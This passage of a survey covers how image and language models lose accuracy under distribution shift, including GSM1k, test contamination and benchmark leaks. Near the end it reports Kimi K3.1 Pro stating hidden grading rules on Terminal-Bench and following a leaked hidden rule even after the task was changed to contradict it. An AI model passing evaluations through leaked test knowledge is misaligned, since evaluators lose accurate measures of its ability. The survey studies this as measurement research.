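WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, beat both on ImageNet and its variants. On camera traps, an equal mixture scored 38.6 on the old cameras and 30.8 on the new ones, well below plain fine-tuning on both. Even the best mixture, with 80% of the weight on the fine-tuned model, scored only 44.8 and 33.1. On satellite images, the best mixture put 90% of the weight on the fine-tuned model and raised worst-region accuracy from 40.2% to 42.1%. Averaging helps less when the pretrained model is worse at the task.

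Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to be more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's features as a combination of a few components from a long list. Many of these components correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. They trained the autoencoder on the features of pretrained CLIP and kept it fixed. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalises CLIP for using components that it did not already use for a given picture, but not for changing the strength of those it did. For example, CLIP can learn to recognise a fire engine by giving more weight to the ladder and less to the red paint.

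The method scored 3.4 points higher on the new cameras than a simple penalty on any change in the features (38.1 against 34.7), though its score varied by 1.6 points between runs. On satellite images, both scored 69.2% ID and 42.8% OOD. Morelli and colleagues describe the gain over simpler penalties as marginal and present better control over what changes as the main benefit.

### Satellite images from later years

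In the FMoW data, training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. New roads and buildings change what the images show, and some regions, such as Africa, have far fewer training images than others.

Fine-tuned CLIP does better on the later images than the networks of 2021. Worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% for the WILDS baseline to 40.2% with plain fine-tuning and 42.8% with SAE-FT. It is much less clear whether the gap narrowed. Morelli and colleagues report an ID accuracy of 69.2% for SAE-FT, but that is an average over all regions. Subtracting the worst-region accuracy in later years from it gives a gap of 26 points, which mixes the effect of time with the difference between regions and so is not comparable with the 16.3 points in WILDS.

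The mixed-training score from WILDS is a better comparison. An ordinary 2021 network reached 48.6% on the worst region when its training set included some images from the later years. CLIP, pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images but given no labelled images from those years, still scores about 6 points lower. For this task, a moderate number of labelled images from the right period helped accuracy more than broad pretraining and a better network combined.

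### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested a far larger change than a new camera in the same collection. They trained models on photographs from African savannas and tested them on photographs from the southwestern United States. The African set has 46 classes and the American set has 16. Many of the animals differ, so a model must often name a species that was not in its training data. CLIP-style models can attempt this because they compare a picture with any list of names.

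The American photographs come in two test groups, one from the cameras used for that dataset's own training set and one from other cameras.

| Model | Training photographs | African test | US, training cameras | US, other cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | None | – | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with adapter | African | 84.8% | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| CLIP with adapter | American | – | 79.5% | 69.1% |
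| WildCLIP | African | 68.7% | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | African | 69.5% | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| BioCLIP, zero-shot | None | – | 21.1% | 14.5% |

An adapter is a small network trained on top of CLIP, which stays fixed. The adapter trained in Africa lost 68.6 points between the African photographs and those from the other American cameras, partly because the American test is harder. An adapter trained on American photographs reached only 69.1% on that test, and the one trained in Africa scored 52.9 points lower. Some of that gap comes from new species rather than new scenery, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

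Zero-shot CLIP was right on 34.7% of the photographs from the other American cameras, but training the adapter on African photographs cut this by more than half. WildCLIP-LwF, which includes a penalty for forgetting what CLIP had already learned, scored 40.2%. The adapter was 15 points more accurate than WildCLIP-LwF in Africa, so anyone choosing between them on that basis would have picked the much worse model for America. For a shift this large, it is not safe to assume that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.

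WildIng, the method that Santamaria and colleagues propose, uses a multimodal language model to describe each photograph. It then compares both the photograph and the description with written descriptions of each species, and averages the two similarities to get a final score. After training on African photographs, WildIng scored 50.1% on the first American group and 40.0% on the second. Most of this performance comes from pretraining, since the same underlying model, Long-CLIP, scored 46.7% and 37.2% without any African training when the class names appeared in sentences about camera traps.

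The American data give a second measure of the loss from a new camera. The adapter trained on American photographs scored 10.4 points lower on photographs from other cameras than on those from its training cameras. Zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on either group, scored 4.5 points lower, so the photographs from the other cameras are probably harder to classify. If that difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount on the probit scale, it accounts for about 3.5 points of the adapter's loss, and the change of camera accounts for the other 7.

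### What the pretraining has to supply

Broad pretraining helped most clearly on camera traps, where the test photographs differed in background, lighting and angle. Web photographs also vary in these ways, so a network can learn from them how an animal looks in different surroundings. This fits the conjecture by Miller and colleagues that varied viewpoints make such pretraining useful for camera traps. Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not make results on tissue slides reliable. Those photographs contain nothing like a change in the strength of haematoxylin, while pretraining on slides exposes a network to many such changes.

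Training on pictures of a relevant subject does not always improve accuracy. BioCLIP was trained on about 10 million pictures of plants, animals and fungi, which are much closer to wildlife monitoring than CLIP's general web collection, but it scored 18 to 20 points lower than CLIP on the American camera traps. Its training pictures may have included too few dark, blurred or partly hidden animals, or the class names may have suited it badly.

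Fine-tuning data matter in the same way. Labelled photographs from old cameras made CLIP far better on new cameras in the same project, where the species were the same and zero-shot CLIP was nearly useless. Labelled photographs from another continent helped much less. They raised WildCLIP at most 6 points above zero-shot CLIP and left the adapter well below it. An agency starting a project in a new region can therefore learn a good deal by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one on a few hundred labelled local photographs. Labelling more, if it can, may be the best use of its money. The adapter trained on American animals had only 12,313 training photographs, about a twentieth as many as the African one, but was right more than four times as often on cameras that were new to both.

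## Losses of language models on new text and new questions

An image classifier trained on ImageNet has an obvious reference distribution because its training images are known. A language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text, often lacks one because its developers train it on a large part of the public web without disclosing which part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a set of news articles or maths problems is new to the model.

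A drop on new questions may come from a distribution shift, or the new questions may just be harder. The model may also have memorised some of the old questions, in which case the old score was too high and the drop is not a real loss. The first large studies avoided much of this problem by using models fine-tuned on one known dataset.

### Questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers are phrases in those passages. Its usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "physicist Marie Curie", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%.

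Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new SQuAD test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The first used other Wikipedia articles from the original list and period. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team kept SQuAD's instructions, hourly pay and passage lengths so that only the source of the text would change. They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

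| Source of new test | Models' average loss (F1 points) | Human loss (F1 points) | Slope of line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The people lost almost as much on new Wikipedia questions as on Amazon reviews, so most of their loss probably comes from small differences between the new questions and answers and the original ones. XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, lost 2.7 points on the Wikipedia questions and 13.4 on the Amazon ones. If the Wikipedia loss is the baseline, the change to product reviews lowered XLNet's score by about 11 points and the people's by almost nothing.

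Miller and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting to the old test. A slope below 1 on new Wikipedia questions could be a sign of it, but the people tested, who could not have overfitted, lost as much on those questions as XLNet did.

On Reddit and Amazon the slopes are above 1, so better models lost less. A weak model that scored 77.2 on SQuAD lost 21.0 points on Amazon, while the variant XLNet-123, which scored 94.9, lost 9.2. The line predicts the scores of individual models only roughly. XLNet and XLNet-123 are 0.2 points apart on SQuAD but 4 points apart on Amazon, and XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than similar models.

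To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers sorted questions by type of answer, by grammar and by the reasoning they required. They then reweighted the models' scores on each type to match the mix in each new test. None of the three classifications explained more than a small part of the loss. About 20% of sampled Reddit and Amazon questions required outside knowledge to match their wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD, but reweighting by reasoning type explained almost none of the loss.

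Training on more varied questions helped some models. Delphi, trained on six question-answering datasets, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, where it beat every SQuAD model. Many other models trained on the same six datasets stayed close to the line.

### Fine-tuned models and models given only a prompt

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. The other datasets include trivia, film plots, medical articles and English exams from China.

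Most models lost accuracy, and the fully fine-tuned ones followed a common line. Their architecture made no difference to effective robustness. Model size also had no strong relation to effective robustness among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of different sizes, with the same pretraining text used within each family. Two training methods designed for robustness gave no visible benefit, and neither did methods that update only a small share of the parameters.

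The way people used a model mattered more. Models were clearly above the line when they answered zero-shot or with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the parameters stay fixed. Fine-tuning reduced this advantage. For large GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, much as it does when people fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet.

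Despite this advantage, the in-context models were no more accurate on new data. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the other datasets. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model SQuAD's conventions, such as how many words to include in an answer, which raises its score there more than elsewhere. SQuAD is also not an in-distribution test for a model that never trained on it, so the comparison has the same problem that Shi and colleagues identified for CLIP and ImageNet.

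The average also covers quite different shifts. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with text from web searches, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. People wrote the questions in the 15 datasets in different ways, so difficulty varies too. According to Miller and colleagues, human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the 15, differ by 10 points.

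### Predicting the loss on one text from the loss on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar line among pretrained models without fine-tuning, using loss instead of accuracy. A model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each word that actually occurs, so lower is better. For test questions, they counted only the words of the correct answer.

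Let *x* be the loss on one dataset and *y* the loss on another. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, the two losses closely followed

*y* ≈ *K* × (*x* − *E*ₓ)^κ + *E*ᵧ.

*E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on each dataset with unlimited training. The researchers fitted *K* and κ to the checkpoints. With invented values of *K* = 1, κ = 0.5, *E*ₓ = 2 and *E*ᵧ = 3, a drop in loss from 3 to 2.25 on the first dataset corresponds to a drop from 4 to 3.5 on the second.

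They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the model size, the length of text a model reads at once, or the optimiser settings only moved models along the curve. Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. Changing the pretraining text moved the whole curve, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

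The table shows six models with about 420 million parameters each, after training on about 8 billion pieces of text. The general loss is an average over five text collections, and the question loss is an average over five tests.

| Pretraining text | Model | General loss | Question loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
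| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The first and third rows have the same general loss, but their question losses differ by 0.74. The question loss differs by at most 0.16 between Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text. This is why Mayilvahanan and colleagues name the pretraining data as the main factor.

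MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, accounts for 0.62 of the 0.74. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, so it probably contains much more exam-like text than C4. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, the C4 model did slightly better. The result therefore does not establish that broader data make models more robust. It could instead reflect how closely the training text resembles the test, which could also explain CLIP's success on sketches.

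The researchers also say they had no matched pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, so their curves relate two losses but do not measure a gap. The models they trained themselves are small, and the experiment covers only pretraining, whereas developers now train models much further after that stage.

### Larger search models and more training queries

The reference distribution is still clear in one language task, dense retrieval, where a network turns a query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages from web searches in English or Chinese. They call performance on held-out searches from the same source "effectiveness". By "OOD robustness"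 they mean performance on other collections, such as medical or news searches, rather than performance above a line.

Both improved steadily with model size, following

loss = (*M* / number of parameters)^μ + δ,

where *M*, μ and δ are constants that they fitted separately for each kind of test. OOD performance improved more gradually than effectiveness as models grew, so the difference between the two widened. With more training data the order reversed, and OOD performance gained more.

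For the Chinese networks, the fitted loss with unlimited parameters (δ) is 0.96 on other collections and 0.07 on the original source. With unlimited training data and the largest network instead, the fitted loss on other collections is 0.12. These are extreme extrapolations, since the largest network had only 87 million parameters, but they agree with the measured trend. Liu and colleagues suggest that more parameters may add "vulnerable neurons", but they give no direct evidence. A simpler possibility is that a larger network learns more from the same searches, and much of what it learns applies only to similar searches.

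### A new copy of an arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many people suspected that some had learned its answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Their study is the closest counterpart in language to the ImageNet replication, which they name as a major inspiration.

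They matched the difficulty in several steps:

1. Annotators saw three GSM8k problems that take a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length, without help from any language model. The mix of lengths matched that of GSM8k.
2. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing its answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit.
3. The researchers discarded some of the rest so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

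Three checks suggest that the new problems match the old ones well. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two older models, whose training data predate GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets, although one of them, GPT-2, solves almost no such problems and so could hardly have shown a difference. The match is still approximate, because fourteen annotators are too few to reveal a small difference in difficulty.

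Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models between April and July 2024. They repeated the comparison with a second prompt that used different solved examples and a different answer format. The losses below come from their unrounded scores, and a minus sign means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Loss in points | Loss with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
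| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models lost accuracy by more than 1.96 standard errors, while chance alone would produce one or two such losses. Losses were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, and the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. A single model's result can depend on the prompt, however. Llama 3 8B lost 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss is clearly above chance only with the second.

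A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8k test with its accuracy loss on GSM1k, and found a weak rank correlation of 0.36. There are exceptions. Math-Shepherd, for example, gave GSM8k a fairly low probability but had the second-largest loss. Its developers may have trained it on problems much like those in GSM8k, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8k, without training on the test itself.

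Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data, so the researchers think that a strong enough model solves new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

### How memorised questions inflate the gap

A short calculation shows why strong models can appear unaffected. Let *a* be the share of unseen problems that a model can solve and *m* the share of the old test that it has memorised. If it gets every memorised problem right, then

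old score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* = *a* + *m* × (1 − *a*).

Memorisation inflates a model's score on the old test by *m* × (1 − *a*), where *m* is the fraction of problems memorised and *a* is the model's accuracy on unseen problems, because memorising a problem helps only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Suppose two models have each memorised 20% of the old test, and neither loses any accuracy to a distribution shift. A model that can solve 50% of unseen problems scores 60% on the old test and appears to lose 10 points on a new one, while a model that can solve 95% scores 96% and appears to lose 1 point.

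If the new test also involves a shift, the effects of memorisation and shift add up. A model that can solve 70% of unseen problems of the old kind and 65% of the new kind loses 5 points to the shift. If it has also memorised 20% of the old test, its old score is 76% and the measured gap is 11 points.

Memorisation can also imitate accuracy on the line. If many models have memorised the same 20% and there is no shift, rearranging the formula gives

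new score = 1.25 × old score − 25.

This is a straight line with a slope above 1. The lines for ImageNet and the Amazon reviews had roughly the same shape, so the shape alone does not distinguish a distribution shift from leaked questions.

For the same reason, a small loss is weak evidence that no test problems leaked into a strong model's training data. GPT-4o failed only 7.1% of the new problems, and the 95% interval for its loss extends to about 2 points. By the formula, it could have memorised more than a quarter of GSM8k (2 / 7.1 = 28%) without a detectable drop. Its score would still be almost right, which matters more to most users than whether it memorised some of the problems.

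### Models trained on the test on purpose

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaks directly by pretraining models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

Models trained with up to ten copies of the test problems in their data solved almost none of them, like models trained without any copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to their maximum. The whole gain came from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models they tested, trained with up to 316 copies, solved at most 0.04%.

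A hundred copies of the test is a large share of the training text for such small models. Each copy has about 1.4 million tokens (pieces of text), so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's roughly 6.9 billion training tokens and about 20% of the smallest model's. Larger models still benefited more from any given number of copies.

Loss was far more sensitive to leaked test data than the score was. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower test loss than the fitted curve predicts for a clean model of any size. A leak can therefore distort a comparison of losses even when it is much too small to change the number of correct answers.

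Training on additional fresh text weakened the effect. So did having the model choose words more randomly when it writes its answer. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut scores to about a fortieth. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones.

These models could not solve any MATH problems without the leak, so they are the extreme case of *a* = 0, in which the old score comes entirely from memory. The experiment does not show how a few copies would affect a model that can already solve most of the problems.

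### Leaks in recent models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked benchmark questions in four public base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The method gives a model a few solved examples and one question, then lets it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt, in order and with the right answers. In one case, a model reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. A question counts as leaked only if the model writes the whole question, any options and the reference answer.

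The table shows the share of each test that leaked. HumanEval has programming problems, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8k | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% |

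The report also recalculates each model's average over 20 tests with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3.

These losses can overstate how much memorisation inflated the scores, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when correct answers to leaked questions were not counted. Only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, and the model answered 86% of those correctly (17.2 / 19.9), compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If both groups are equally hard, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74, and the model would score about 5 points lower on an equally hard new test with no leaked questions.

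The strict matching rule misses questions that a model has memorized only in part, so some of the remaining fifth may also have leaked, and the true inflation could be larger. The rule can also produce false matches. About 13% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, matched for every model, probably because a model can generate one sentence of a pair by altering the other.

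There are also signs of leaks after pretraining. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. While solving 63 of these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules in nine, compared with one for Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules could be educated guesses. For example, in one task the model listed the vocal ranges for a choral piece, which it could have learned from music textbooks. The experiment repeats an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which found stronger evidence. After they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

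### Fresh tests for newer models

To avoid leaks, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate a new test every six months from new research papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or choose the passage that comes next. They measure overestimation between a public and a private test in the same field as twice the difference between the two scores, divided by their sum. A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one has an overestimation of 2 × 40 / 120 = 0.67.

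A model that had not overfit the public test would get the same 0.67 if ordering sentences were simply the harder task. The measure is therefore weak evidence about a single model. It is more useful for comparing models on the same pair of tests, where a model that ranks much lower on the private test than on the public one is more likely to have overfit.

Another way is to alter old tasks slightly. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a test called DeepSWE, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison with two 2026 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% of its attempts at the changed ones, a loss of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, a loss of 13.3 points.

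These losses are much larger than any on GSM1k, although both models are far more capable than those of 2024. They are still consistent with the finding that strong models lose little. Programming tasks are much longer than school maths problems, and both models still failed a good share of them, so by the formula, memory can raise scores more on these tasks.

The shift is also synthetic, and the edits may have made the tasks harder. If memory alone caused Kimi's loss, the model must have memorised about half of the original tasks (15.8 / 32.0). Testing a group of programmers on both versions, or testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared, would show how much of the loss comes from difficulty. GSM1k had both kinds of check.
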